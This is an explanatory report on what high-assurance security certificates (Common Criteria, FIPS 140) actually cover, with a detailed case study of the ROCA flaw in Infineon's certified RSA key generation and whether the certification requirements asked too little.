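# Vulnerabilities and failures in products certified at the highest assurance levels

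## What a high-assurance certificate claims

Governments, banks and manufacturers buy security chips that they cannot inspect themselves, so they rely on certificates. An independent laboratory examines the product, and a public body confirms the laboratory's work. Some chips that passed the strictest evaluations in commercial use still produced or leaked keys that outsiders could recover. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) lists ROCA, Minerva and TPM-Fail as flaws in products certified at high levels. ROCA was a fault in how Infineon chips generated keys for the RSA encryption method.

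Whether those certificates were wrong depends on what they covered, which is a good deal less than the word "certified" suggests.

### How an evaluation runs

Most of the certificates at issue fall under the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Accredited laboratories evaluate the products, and national bodies certify them. An evaluation takes months, sometimes years, and Janovsky and colleagues put the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

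The vendor first writes a security target, a document stating what the product is supposed to do, against which threats and under which assumptions. Usually the vendor starts from a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for a class of products such as smartcard chips. The security target also defines the target of evaluation, the part of the product, in a stated version and configuration, that the laboratory will examine. The evaluators treat everything else as the product's environment and assume that it works as intended.

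The laboratory, which the vendor chooses and pays, then evaluates the product. Patel (2026), drawing on experience as an evaluator at an accredited US laboratory, says in *SoK* that evaluators set the product up from the vendor's own manuals, run the prescribed tests, look for vulnerabilities, and keep evidence for every verdict. The laboratory submits its findings to the national body in an evaluation technical report, which stays confidential. The national body reviews the work, issues the certificate, and publishes a certification report together with the security target. An outsider investigating how a flaw got through can therefore read the vendor's promises and the verdict, but usually can't find out which attacks the laboratory tried.

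One example is the certification report that BSI (2017), Germany's federal office for information security, issued for Infineon's M7892 smartcard chip, which came with Infineon's RSA library. Infineon developed the product and applied for the certificate. The laboratory, TÜV Informationstechnik, finished its evaluation on 30 August 2017, and BSI signed on 5 September. The evaluators concluded from their penetration tests that, in its intended environment, the chip resisted attackers "with high attack potential", the top grade.

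The same report heavily qualifies that verdict. The verdict applies to only one version of the chip and its libraries, and only if the customer follows every instruction in the manuals. BSI confirms the assurance only as of the date of certification, because attack methods improve, and the certificate expires after five years unless the vendor renews it. BSI does not warrant or endorse the product, and it did not rate the strength of the cryptographic algorithms. The laboratory reused results from a 2015 evaluation and concentrated on a newly added library for symmetric encryption and on some changes to the cryptographic functions.

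According to Patel, a certificate means only that an accredited laboratory examined a specific version of the product, in a specific configuration, against the requirements in its security target, and that a national body reviewed the work. It does not mean that the product is free of vulnerabilities.

### What rises from EAL1 to EAL7

The most prominent figure on a certificate is usually the evaluation assurance level, or EAL, which runs from 1 to 7. Common Criteria (2022) defines each level as a package of evidence the vendor must supply and checks the evaluators must make. ISO (2026) has since published a new edition of the part that contains these packages. Each package includes one requirement from AVA_VAN, the vulnerability-analysis family, which has its own scale from 1 to 5.

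| Level | What it adds to the level below | AVA_VAN | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Interface specification, manuals, a search for publicly known flaws | 1 | Basic |
| EAL2 | Outline of the design, the vendor's own test results | 2 | Basic |
| EAL3 | Fuller test coverage, controls on the development site | 2 | Basic |
| EAL4 | Modular design, source code or its hardware equivalent | 3 | Enhanced-basic |
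| EAL5 | Semi-formal design descriptions, a better-structured design | 4 | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Formal model of selected security policies | 5 | High |
| EAL7 | Formal specification and formal high-level design, confirmation of all the vendor's tests | 5 | High |

"Semi-formal" means a notation with fixed syntax and defined meanings, such as a state diagram. "Formal" means a mathematical language with rules of inference for proving statements. EAL6 is the lowest level that requires formal models, and these describe policies, not the running code.

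Higher levels in the table require more evidence and scrutiny. The level does not measure how secure the product is or how much of it lies inside the target of evaluation. A vendor could take a very small component to EAL7, and in practice only small components are candidates, because Common Criteria limits EAL7 to products with "tightly focused security functionality". It also puts EAL4 as the highest level at which retrofitting an existing product line is likely to make economic sense. The vulnerability analysis is no more demanding at EAL7 than at EAL6, since the evaluator has better design evidence but assumes the same attacker.

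Vendors may exceed a package's requirements but not fall below them. They can add a requirement that the package lacks or replace one with a stricter member of the same family, and the certificate then carries a plus sign. An EAL4+ product can therefore hold AVA_VAN.5, the vulnerability analysis otherwise found at EAL6 and EAL7, while its design evidence is still that of EAL4. A buyer can learn little from the plus sign alone. A Samsung chip that sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* lists at EAL5+ received its plus partly for AVA_VAN.5, which is much stricter than what EAL5 requires. The Infineon chip received its plus, at EAL6, for a requirement about how the vendor handles flaws after release.

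Fewer countries recognise certificates at the highest levels. More than thirty countries accept one another's certificates under a worldwide arrangement, but the 2014 version generally covers them only up to EAL2. The older rules still applied to the Infineon chip, so the other signatories recognised its certificate only up to EAL4, while members of the smaller European agreement recognised all of it. According to Patel, the United States has dropped EALs from its own scheme and instead requires every product in a category to match the same protection profile exactly.

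### How evaluators score an attack

At AVA_VAN.5, evaluators have to plan their search for vulnerabilities in advance, deciding what evidence to examine and what kinds of weakness to suspect. They work through all the design documents following that plan, and search conference papers and university theses for attacks that might apply to the product. They then test the product and calculate the attack potential of any attack that works.

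The general method, which Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) sets out, adds up points for five factors:

- time, from 0 points for a day or less to 19 for more than six months
- expertise, from 0 for a layman to 8 for experts in several fields
- knowledge of the product, from 0 for public information to 11 for closely guarded secrets
- opportunity, from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for access lasting a month or more, or needing a hundred or more samples
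- equipment, from 0 for standard tools to 9 for several kinds of purpose-built apparatus

An attack scoring 20 to 24 is rated "high", and one scoring 25 or more is rated "beyond high". A product fails AVA_VAN.5 if any attack scoring 24 or less defeats one of its security requirements.

Suppose an attack on a chip requires an expert (6 points), two months (7), documents that the vendor shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3), a handful of sample chips (1) and specialised measuring equipment (4). The total is 21, so the chip fails AVA_VAN.5, though it would still pass AVA_VAN.4. If the same attack takes four months, time scores 13 points instead of 7, the total rises to 27, and the chip passes AVA_VAN.5. The evaluators record the weakness as a "residual vulnerability", and the chip still gets its certificate.

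Even at the highest grade, a working attack contradicts a certificate only if it requires no more than the assumed attack potential. The methodology's drafters acknowledge that their point values are "not mathematically proven", and the thresholds look like conventions. Evaluators also have little reason to look for harder attacks, since the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) confirms that they need not test for attacks that exceed the assumed potential.

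Smartcard chips, which account for much of this report, have their own scoring rules. Under ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), written for the European Union's certification scheme, the laboratory adds two scores for each attack, one for the effort of finding and demonstrating it once and one for the effort of repeating it on another card from a ready-made script. The two are scored separately because once somebody publishes the script, everyone else needs only the second effort. If the first attack extracts a master key shared by all the cards, repetition earns no points, and the lower total reflects the product's weakness. The minimum score for resistance to a high-potential attacker is 31 points in GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), against 25 in the general method, so readers need to know which table a score came from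 to interpret it.

Evaluators also have limited time. ENISA suggests about three person-months of AVA_VAN.5 testing for a new chip, and observes that an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking one. Evaluators may estimate how long a full attack would take instead of carrying it out, and the developer may dispute the estimate before the certification body settles it. Academic researchers who study products after certification have no such time limit and can choose their target.

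Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) covers side channels, meaning leaks of a secret through timing, power use or electromagnetic emission, but the Common Criteria methodology excludes attacks that rely on a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm. Evaluators instead check, as part of the design review and functional testing, that the product implements the algorithm correctly. That seems sensible for a published algorithm that cryptographers have studied for decades. It is much less reassuring where a vendor has devised its own method for part of the cryptography, since a laboratory can then confirm that the code matches the design without anyone having assessed whether the design is sound.

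### Products built on certified parts

A bank card or an electronic passport combines a chip from one company with an operating system and applications that often come from other companies. Re-examining the chip for every product that uses it would repeat the same work, so the Common Criteria allow composite evaluation, in which the product's evaluators rely on the chip's existing certificate.

To make that possible, the chip's laboratory prepares a version of its technical report for other laboratories, as it did for the M7892. The card's laboratory accepts those results and checks that the card's software follows the chip's manuals, because some protections only work if the software switches them on or completes them. ENISA estimates that AVA_VAN.5 testing for such a product takes one to three person-months.

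When other certificates rest on a chip's evaluation, a mistake in that evaluation passes into all of them. BSI recommends reassessing a chip regularly, for instance every year, if other evaluations depend on its results. These dependencies are hard to trace. There was no usable register of which certified products refer to which others, so Janovsky and colleagues had to build software that works this out from thousands of certification documents.

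### FIPS 140 and the meaning of "highest assurance"

Encryption hardware sold in North America often carries a different certificate, issued under FIPS 140, the US standard for validating cryptographic modules (the hardware or software that holds keys and performs encryption). Accredited laboratories test the modules, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Canadian counterpart validate the results. The standard sets the requirements for each of its four levels, so vendors don't set their own security claims as they do in a security target.

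Level 1 requires approved algorithms, correctly implemented, in ordinary production-grade components. Level 2 adds evidence of tampering, such as seals, and requires operators to authenticate by role. At level 3 the module must resist intrusion, erase its keys if somebody opens the cover, and identify operators individually. Level 4 requires a protective envelope that detects penetration from any direction, and defences against an attacker who pushes the voltage or temperature outside the normal range. Much of what the higher levels add is protection against physical attack, and a module can reach level 4 with the same encryption algorithms it would use at level 1.

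In this report, "highest assurance" covers products certified at EAL5 or above, products with AVA_VAN.5 at any EAL, and modules validated at FIPS 140 level 4. It also covers flight software at Level A of the aviation standard DO-178C, which applies where a software failure could contribute to a catastrophe for the aircraft. EAL4+ products with AVA_VAN.5 are included because their evaluators had to assume the same attacker as at EAL7. Their lower EAL reflects the quality of their design documentation rather than their resistance to attack.

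### Three questions to ask of a flaw

When a certified product turns out to be broken, people tend to blame the standard, the conditions stated in the certificate, or the laboratory. Three questions, asked in order, help to distinguish these causes. This test is original to this report, and no certification body uses it.

1. Were the flawed part, the way people used it and the attack all within the security target? If not, the cause is a scope exclusion.
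2. If they were, could a product meet every stated requirement and still have the flaw? If so, the cause is a specification gap.
3. If it could not, which requirement did the flaw break? The evaluators passed the product on that requirement, so the cause is an evaluation weakness.

For FIPS 140 and flight software, the standard's requirements and the product's stated boundary take the place of the security target.

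The second question is the hardest to answer. AVA_VAN.5 is itself a stated requirement, and a very broad one, so almost any low-effort attack on an evaluated function violates it and points to an evaluation weakness. A flaw in a cryptographic algorithm falls outside AVA_VAN, however, so it may well be a specification gap. Reasonable people can disagree about how to classify a particular flaw. An evaluation weakness does not necessarily mean the laboratory was careless, because the attack may have been unknown at the time.

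A single flaw can also have several causes. A requirement may be too vague to rule the flaw out, and the laboratory may also fail to run a test that would have found it. The same faulty library may be inside one product's boundary and outside another's.

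## How the ROCA flaw made certified chips generate weak keys

RSA is a method for encrypting and signing data with a pair of keys, one public and one private. To create a pair, a device chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, keeps them secret, and publishes their product N, the modulus. Anyone who can factor N into p and q can compute the private key, then read the owner's encrypted messages and forge the owner's signature. If the device chose the primes at random, nobody knows a practical way to factor a large N on an ordinary computer. In 2017, N was usually 2048 bits (binary digits) long, the product of two 1024-bit primes. The longest N without a special weakness that anyone had factored by then had 768 bits.

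Infineon's RSA library generated primes with a shortcut that gave them all a common structure. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked out that structure and used it to compute private keys from public keys alone. The faulty library, version 1.02.013, had been certified more than once. Bernstein and Lange (2017), in *Reconstructing ROCA*, point to several German and French certificates for products that include it, among them one for the M7892 chip described above.

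### Why a chip maker wants a shortcut

A device normally finds a prime by picking random numbers of the right length and testing each one until it finds a prime. Only about one in 710 numbers of 1024 bits is prime, and each test involves raising a large number to a large power, which is slow on a smartcard. Švenda, Nemec and colleagues (2016) collected keys from 16 types of smartcard for *The Million-Key Question*. A single card typically took two to three weeks to produce a million 512-bit key pairs, or between one and two seconds per pair, and longer keys take longer.

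Most of the failed tests are avoidable, because most random numbers are divisible by 2, 3, 5 or some other small prime. Let M be the product of the first n primes (2·3·5·7 and so on). A number that shares no factor with M is not divisible by any of those primes. If n is 126, a device that tests only such numbers needs about 61 attempts on average to find a 1024-bit prime, instead of 710.

Joye and Paillier, in *Fast Generation of Prime Numbers on Portable Devices*, published a method of this kind in 2006, remarking that algorithms for generating primes "remain scarcely investigated". In outline it works as follows:

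1. Choose a random multiple of M, written k·M.
2. Choose a random starting number u that shares no factor with M.
3. Test whether k·M + u is prime.
4. If it is not, double u, keep only the remainder after dividing by M, and test again.

M is odd in this version, so doubling never introduces a common factor. Because u starts at a random value, the device can reach every permissible remainder. Nemec and colleagues put the loss of randomness at half a bit, which is negligible.

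Infineon's method looks like a simplification of this one. Nemec and colleagues compare the two in their slides *Factorization of widely used RSA moduli*. The important difference is in step 2, where Infineon's library used the fixed number 65537 and its powers instead of a random starting number. The motive was probably speed. Bernstein and Lange raise the possibility of a deliberate weakness that the company could later pass off as an oversight, but they give no evidence of intent.

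### The structure of the primes

All primes from the library have the form

p = k·M + (65537^a mod M)

where "mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M. The whole numbers k and a vary from prime to prime, while M is the same for every key of a given length. Any number can be written as a multiple of M plus a remainder, so that part of the formula is harmless. The trouble is that the remainder has to be a power of 65537. (The same number is also the usual public exponent in RSA, but that has nothing to do with the flaw.)

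This severely restricts the possible primes. M is nearly as long as the prime itself, so the remainder accounts for most of the prime and k for only a small part. The powers of 65537 also cover only a tiny fraction of the remainders that a random prime could leave.

| Key length | M is the product of all primes up to | Length of M | Randomness lost in each prime | Randomness left in each prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
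| 512 bits | 167 | 219 bits | 154 bits | 99 bits |
| 1024 bits | 353 | 475 bits | 337 bits | 172 bits |
| 2048 bits | 701 | 971 bits | 712 bits | 309 bits |
| 3072 bits | 701 | 971 bits | 712 bits | 821 bits |
| 4096 bits | 1427 | 1,962 bits | 1,524 bits | 520 bits |

The discoverers give both randomness figures for 512-bit keys; the figures for longer keys come from the same calculation, using the discoverers' values. Each bit lost halves the number of primes the chip could have chosen. This loss alone does not break the keys, because even a pool of 2^99 primes is too large to search one by one, let alone 2^309. An attacker also needs a way to exploit the primes' structure, which the large M makes possible.

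The chips' random number generator worked correctly. It produced good values of k and a, so statistical tests on its output would have shown nothing unusual. But every chip with Infineon's library produced structured primes every time. In an earlier failure in Taiwan, by contrast, a faulty generator in some citizens' smartcards produced keys that shared primes. Bernstein, Lange and others broke 184 of those keys, 103 by looking for common factors and 81 with a version of the mathematics later used in the ROCA attack.

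### A small example

The arithmetic is easier to follow with M = 2·3·5·7 = 210. There are 48 remainders below 210 that share no factor with it, and a random large prime can leave any of them. Dividing 65537 by 210 leaves 17, so for this purpose the powers of 65537 are the powers of 17. Multiplying by 17 over and over, and keeping only the remainder each time, gives

17, 79, 83, 151, 47, 169, 143, 121, 167, 109, 173, 1

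and then 17 again. The library could therefore reach only 12 of the 48 remainders.

A different base would not have fixed the design. Bernstein and Lange note that no number has more than 12 distinct powers modulo 210, and a similar limit applies to any M with at least two odd prime factors. But using 65537 did make the problem worse modulo some primes. Modulo 11, it is equivalent to 10, whose only powers are 1 and 10, whereas the powers of 2 include all ten nonzero remainders.

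Suppose the chip picks k = 1 for both primes, with a = 1 for the first and a = 3 for the second. It gets p = 210 + 17 = 227 and q = 210 + 83 = 293, both prime. The public modulus is N = 227 × 293 = 66511, and dividing that by 210 leaves 151, the fourth number in the list, or 17^4. This happens because multiplying powers of 17 adds their exponents, here 1 + 3 = 4. The remainder of N is therefore always in the list, and anyone can compute it because N is public.

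### Recognising a weak key

If M were 210, the check would be useless because a quarter of all sound keys would be in the list by chance. With the real M, the chance that a random 512-bit modulus is in the list is about 1 in 2^154, and it is even smaller for longer keys. Nemec and colleagues call this property a fingerprint. They tested it on 3 million keys from the library and missed none. They also tested it on a million keys from OpenSSL, a widely used software library, and got no false alarms.

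The check takes microseconds on an ordinary laptop. It tests whether N is a power of 65537 modulo M, which is a discrete logarithm problem. Such problems are hard enough in general that other encryption methods rely on them, but this one is easy because M is a product of small primes, so a program can solve it in small pieces and combine the answers.

Simple division reveals some of the bias. Nemec and colleagues observed that the modulus N of a flawed key always leaves a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11, although a sound key can leave any of ten remainders. When divided by 37, it leaves only 1, 10 or 26, out of 36 possibilities. Ten keys from one card would have been enough to raise suspicion, because the chance that ten sound keys all leave 1 or 10 when divided by 11 is about one in ten million. But division by 3, 5 or 7 shows no bias, so somebody would have had to think of trying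 11.

The fingerprint lets owners check whether they need new keys, but it also lets attackers search a directory of millions of public keys and use computing time only on those they can break.

### From the public key to the private key

In 1996 the mathematician Don Coppersmith showed that anyone who knows half the bits of one prime can compute the rest efficiently. With a small change, his method also works for someone who instead knows the prime's remainder when divided by some large number. This suggests an attack on Infineon's keys in which the attacker guesses a, computes the remainder 65537^a mod M, and uses Coppersmith's method to find k. If the guess is right, k and the remainder give p, which breaks the key.

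The obstacle is the number of guesses, each of which requires a run of Coppersmith's method. There are about 2^61 guesses for a 512-bit key and about 2^255 for a 2048-bit key, which is far beyond any conceivable computer.

But a correct guess would reveal much more than the attacker needs. Coppersmith's method requires 512 of the 1024 bits in each prime of a 2048-bit key, and the remainder modulo M supplies about 971. Nemec and colleagues saw that an attacker can give up the surplus in exchange for fewer guesses. They replaced M with a smaller number M', made by leaving out some of the small primes. Since M' divides M, the prime still has the same form,

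p = k'·M' + (65537^a' mod M')

with a larger k' and fewer possibilities for a'.

In the small example, leaving out the 7 gives M' = 30. The powers of 17 modulo 30 are 17, 19, 23 and 1, so there are four possible remainders instead of twelve. An attacker who wants to factor 66511 can guess the remainder 17 and try 17, 47, 77 and so on in steps of 30. The eighth number is 227, which divides 66511. With a real 2048-bit key, k' is about 470 bits long, so trying each candidate is infeasible and the attacker has to use Coppersmith's method to find k' directly.

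The attacker should leave out primes that multiply the number of guesses while contributing little information. Such primes exist because the number of distinct powers modulo M is the least common multiple of the numbers of distinct powers modulo each small prime. In the M for 512-bit keys, 167 is the only prime responsible for a factor of 83 in the count, so removing it shortens M by 7.4 bits and divides the number of guesses by 83. Removing a factor of 17 is much less efficient, since the attacker has to drop both 103 and 137, which shortens M by 13.8 bits and divides the guesses by only 17. Nemec and colleagues searched for the best combination with a program that repeatedly made the most efficient removal available and then tried nearby alternatives. They also had to keep M' long enough, because Coppersmith's method slows down sharply as the known part approaches the minimum. The search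 is needed only once for each key length because the resulting M' works for every key of that length.

The attacker can also halve the search. The fingerprint test yields the sum of the exponents belonging to p and q, and one of those exponents must lie in a particular half of the range. Finding either prime is enough, so the attacker need only search that half.

For each guess, the attacker then uses Coppersmith's method to look for k'. If the guessed remainder r is right, x·M' + r is a multiple of p when x equals k'. The attacker does not know p but does know N, which is also a multiple of p. From x·M' + r and N, the attacker can build a family of polynomials in x whose values at x = k' are all multiples of the same power of p, say p^m. Any sum of multiples of these polynomials has the same property. A standard procedure, the LLL algorithm, finds a sum whose coefficients are so small that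 its value at k' is smaller in size than p^m. That value must be zero, because zero is the only multiple of p^m that small, so k' solves an ordinary polynomial equation and textbook methods can find it. If the guess is wrong, no factor of N appears and the attacker tries the next one.

An attacker could exploit the flaw with existing mathematics. Bernstein and Lange trace back to 1984 the methods for finding a divisor that leaves a known remainder, and the version that suffices for this attack dates from 1998.

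### What an attack costs

For 2048-bit keys, using M' cuts the number of guesses from about 2^255 to about 2^34, and each guess takes a fifth of a second. Nemec and colleagues measured the times below on one core of a 2014 server processor. The worst case is the time to try every guess. The average is half that, because the right guess is equally likely to be anywhere in the range.

| Key length | Guesses using M | Guesses using M' | Time per guess | Worst case | Average |
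|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 2^61 | 2^19 | 12 milliseconds | 1.9 hours | 1 hour |
| 1024 bits | 2^134 | 2^29 | 15 milliseconds | 97 days | 49 days |
| 2048 bits | 2^255 | 2^34 | 0.2 seconds | 141 years | 70 years |
| 3072 bits | 2^255 | 2^99 | 19 minutes | 2.8 × 10^25 years | 1.4 × 10^25 years |
| 4096 bits | 2^434 | 2^55 | 1.1 seconds | 1.3 billion years | 640 million years |

The guesses are independent of one another, so an attacker can divide them among as many processors as they can afford. A 2048-bit key that would take one core about 70 years on average would take a thousand cores about 26 days. On rented Amazon servers at 2017 prices, breaking a key would cost at most 6 cents for 512 bits, $76 for 1024 bits and about $40,000 for 2048 bits, and half as much on average. An attacker who already owned the machines and broke many keys would pay little more than the electricity,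 at most $1.78 for a 1024-bit key and $944 for a 2048-bit key.

The team factored randomly chosen 512-bit and 1024-bit keys outright, but doing the same for 2048-bit keys was too expensive. Instead, they generated 137,000 keys on a vulnerable card, exported the private keys so that they knew where each correct guess lay, and ran the attack on the 24 keys that needed the fewest guesses. Each run finished within a week, and the time rose in proportion to the number of guesses, as expected. The 141 years is therefore an extrapolation, but a fairly safe one, since every guess is the same kind of computation.

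Other people soon made the attack faster. The team announced the flaw on 16 October 2017 and held back the method for two weeks, but released a tool for checking keys. Bernstein and Lange read the tool's source code, saw the restricted remainders modulo 11 and 37, and guessed that the primes were powers of a fixed number. They had the main ideas within a day. Within a week of part-time work, they had an attack on 2048-bit keys that ran 5 to 25 per cent faster than the original. In his master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *ROCA rünnaku optimiseerimine (CVE-2017-15361)*, Bruno Produit later used further regularities in keys from the affected cards to cut the 140.8 processor-years to 35.2 for nine keys in ten, and to 70.4 for the rest.

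An official estimate for Estonia's identity cards, which citizens also use to vote online, put the cost of breaking one card at 80,000 euros and of breaking all 750,000 at 60 billion euros. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers later got the cost down to $20,000 per card. Bernstein and Lange argued that the real cost was thousands of times below the official estimate, or a few tens of euros per card at most. The published measurements don't support a figure that low, since electricity alone came to around $470 for an average 2048-bit key. But Bernstein and Lange saw many possible speed-ups that they had not programmed, and an election official would have been unwise to rely on the official estimate.

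### Why some longer keys are weaker

With Infineon's library, a 1280-bit RSA key was harder to break than a 2048-bit key, and a 3072-bit key was much harder to break than a 4096-bit one, although people usually assume that longer keys are stronger.

The library changed M only at certain key lengths, so longer keys were not always harder to attack. It used the same 971-bit M for every key from 1984 to 3936 bits. To apply Coppersmith's method, the attacker needs a remainder at least a quarter as long as N. For a 2048-bit key that is 512 bits, which leaves 459 bits of M that the attacker can give up to reduce the number of guesses. For a 3072-bit key it is 768 bits, which leaves only 203. At 3936 bits the attacker needs 984 bits, more than the 971 in M, so the attack does not work. At 3968 bits the library switched to a 1962-bit M, which again gave the attacker a large surplus.

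The same pattern repeats at shorter key lengths. CRoCS's *ROCA* (2017), the disclosure page from the discoverers' laboratory at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, lists three ranges in which breaking a key is practical, taking at most 1,000 processor-years: 512 to 704 bits, 992 to 1216, and 1984 to 2144. Most systems used 1024 or 2048 bits, which both lie near the bottom of a range, where the attacker has the most spare information about the primes to trade for a faster search. The researchers suggested unusual lengths such as 3936 bits only as a last resort, because somebody might improve the attack.

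### How outsiders found it

The discovery began when Švenda and colleagues investigated whether a public key can be used to identify the program or card that generated it. They collected more than 60 million newly generated key pairs from 22 software libraries and 16 types of smartcard, only one of them from Infineon. They could read the code of open-source libraries, but card makers keep their code and documentation confidential. The team therefore put a small program on each card to generate keys and export them, including the private keys, and ran up to twenty card readers in parallel for weeks.

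The keys from Infineon's card looked different from those of every other source. The 2016 paper identifies some sources as using a non-traditional algorithm, "functionally unknown, but statistically observable". It also reports several cases of needlessly reduced randomness, and concludes that none of them would let an attacker factor keys in practice. That conclusion turned out to be wrong for the Infineon keys. Several of the same researchers went back to the unusual remainders and recovered the formula from the keys, without ever seeing the library's source code or compiled code. They had the attack by the end of January 2017.

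Bernstein and Lange's "best guess" was that serious attackers had found the flaw years earlier and had been quietly using it, but they present no case of such an attack. The speed of their own reconstruction makes the guess more believable, since the bias was visible in print from August 2016 and to anyone with a card before that. But they say their reconstruction was not independent. They knew in advance that a weakness existed and had a tool that pointed to it, and an attacker starting in 2014 would have had neither advantage.

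### Which devices were affected

The flaw was in a library that Infineon supplied with its chips, and other companies built the chips into their own products. CERT Coordination Center's *Infineon RSA library does not properly generate RSA key pairs* (2017) lists products from 13 vendors, including computers from Dell, Fujitsu, Lenovo and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Google's Chrome OS, cards from Gemalto, and the YubiKey 4, a small device for logging in and signing. In the computers, the chip was a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which sits on the main circuit board and protects the keys for encrypting the disk and checking the software at start-up.

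To find out how common the weak keys were, Nemec and colleagues ran the fingerprint test on every large collection of public keys they could get, and on small samples where no collection existed.

| Where they looked | Number checked | Number with the fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian identity cards | 130,152 citizens | 71,417 |
| Estonian e-residents' cards | 4,414 | 4,414 |
| Laptops with a TPM | 41 | 10 |
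| Keys for PGP, an email encryption program | 9 million | 2,892 |
| GitHub developers' login keys | 4.7 million | 447 |
| Website certificates | more than 100 million | 15 keys |
| Certification authorities that browsers trust | 2,042 | 0 |
| Bank payment cards | 13 | 0 |

Weak keys were common on official identity documents but almost absent from the public web, where servers mostly generate their keys in ordinary software. Most people with weak keys had been issued secure hardware, or had bought it, because they had more to protect. Slovak identity cards also had weak keys, though researchers could test only a handful.

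Not all of these keys were practical to break. Fewer than a thousand of the PGP keys were 1024 or 2048 bits long, because many YubiKey owners had chosen 4096 bits. The Estonian keys and the keys inside the TPMs were all 2048 bits. A thief who had the TPM's storage key could in principle decrypt the disk of a stolen laptop that relied on Microsoft's BitLocker and a PIN, though the researchers did not try this.

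The total number of affected devices is uncertain because nobody has a complete list. Every Infineon TPM from 2013 or later in the laptop sample was vulnerable, and the library dates from 2012 or earlier. Nemec and colleagues estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. CRoCS counted about 760,000 confirmed weak keys and thought the true number might be a hundred to a thousand times greater.

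The source of some of the weak keys is unclear. The 15 website keys, nearly all of which appeared to belong to industrial control systems, have the same fingerprint as keys from Infineon's smartcards and TPMs, but most begin with digits outside the range those chips produce. The researchers suspect that a second implementation used the same formula.

The flaw was only in how the chips generated RSA keys. They stored and used sound keys safely, and their keys for elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative to RSA, were unaffected. Yubico, the maker of the YubiKey, had been advising customers to generate their RSA keys on a computer and copy them to the device, so that they would have a backup if it broke. Customers who followed that advice avoided the flaw.

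## The view that the requirements asked for too little

A laboratory checks a product against written requirements. If no requirement rules out a particular flaw, the laboratory can do its work correctly and still pass a product that has it, and more skill or time would not change the verdict. On this view, the fault lies with those who wrote and accepted the requirements. Under the Common Criteria, these are mainly the vendor, who writes the security target, and the certification body, which accepts it.

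ROCA seems to fit this description well. Suppose an evaluator has the chip generate a thousand keys, then checks that p and q are prime, that N has the requested length, and that the private key decrypts what the public key encrypts. Infineon's chips would pass every time. The flaw was that the chips could never produce a huge number of primes, and an evaluator would look for that only if a requirement called for it or they already suspected a problem.

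Ingo Schubert, who worked for the security company RSA, argued along these lines ten days after the disclosure, in a post called *ROCA: Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out*. He wrote that a certificate confirms that a product implements a function securely, not that the function itself is secure. The security of the function used here, fast prime generation, "was never part of the evaluation", he wrote. Schubert also suspected that the certificate did not mention the choice of primes at all, but he was looking at a different Infineon certificate and said he wasn't sure it covered the affected chip. The documents for the M7892, which did come with the faulty library, are a better test.

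### What the M7892 documents asked of key generation

The 2017 certificate can't show how the flaw passed evaluation, because Infineon had known about ROCA for seven months when BSI signed it. The previous certificate dates from November 2015. *Security Target Lite M7892 B11* (Buchmüller, 2015), the public version of Infineon's security target, names RSA library 1.02.013 as an optional part of the target of evaluation. It also lists RSA key generation among the chip's security functional requirements, under a separate heading from encryption and signing. So Infineon did submit key generation for evaluation, and Schubert's suspicion was wrong for this chip.

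According to Buchmüller, the hardware, firmware and optional software came from the same design sources as a version already certified under a procedure from 2012. Infineon needed the new certificate because it had changed the user manuals. Evaluators therefore probably first approved the prime generator around 2012, and the evaluators in 2015 had little reason to re-examine it.

The Common Criteria's standard form for key-generation requirements, FCS_CKM.1, is a single sentence with blanks where the vendor enters the name of a key-generation algorithm, the key sizes, and a list of standards to meet. The form does not specify how unpredictable the keys must be, and a vendor can add that requirement only by naming a standard that includes it. *Infineon Security Controller M7892 B11*, an index entry that sec-certs compiled automatically for the 2015 certificate, lists FCS_CKM.1 as appearing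 in the security target.

According to BSI (2020), Infineon filled in the blanks for a newer version of the library, 2.07.003, with "Proprietary" for the algorithm and 1976 to 4096 bits for the key sizes. The generated keys meet sections 3.1 and 3.2 of PKCS #1, a widely used RSA standard, and one subsection of the IEEE P1363 standard.

Those two sections of PKCS #1 define what an RSA key consists of. The modulus must be the product of different odd primes, and the public and private exponents must match. The sections don't specify how the device should choose the primes. Every key with the ROCA flaw satisfies both sections, and so would the keys from a chip that gave every customer the same two primes.

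The claim for the newer library also describes only finished keys, but unpredictability is a property of the process that makes them. How unpredictable the number 293 is, for example, depends on which other numbers the chip might have picked. A requirement that describes only what a key must look like therefore can't ensure that the chip chooses from a wide enough range.

BSI's table restricts these entries to the newer library, and Infineon may have worded the older requirement differently. There is some indirect evidence that it did not. The sec-certs index lists PKCS #1 for the 2015 security target but not FIPS 186, the US standard that includes detailed rules for generating RSA primes. The index does list FIPS 186 for BSI's accompanying report, but in the 2020 table BSI cites it only to identify elliptic curves. This evidence is suggestive at best, because an automatic search can miss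 a reference.

The documents ask for more at other points in the life of a key:

| Step | What the M7892 reports describe |
|---|---|
| Producing random bits | An assessment under AIS 31, BSI's method for physical random number generators |
| Turning the bits into primes | A proprietary method (2020, newer library only) |
| Form of the finished key | Sections of PKCS #1 and IEEE P1363 (2020, newer library only) |
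| Using the private key | Protection against power analysis and deliberately induced faults |

Infineon's flaw was in the second step.

Nemec and colleagues give the best reason to doubt that there was a gap in the requirements. They observe that published standards for RSA key generation, such as IEEE 1363, differ on the form the primes should take, but that under all of them the primes should be random and have a large amount of entropy (unpredictability measured in bits). An evaluator who held Infineon to the general expectations of such a standard would have had grounds to fail the library. But a vendor who cites one subsection can reply that it promised to meet only that subsection, a legalistic answer that evaluation against written claims encourages.

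### Whether BSI had excluded the question

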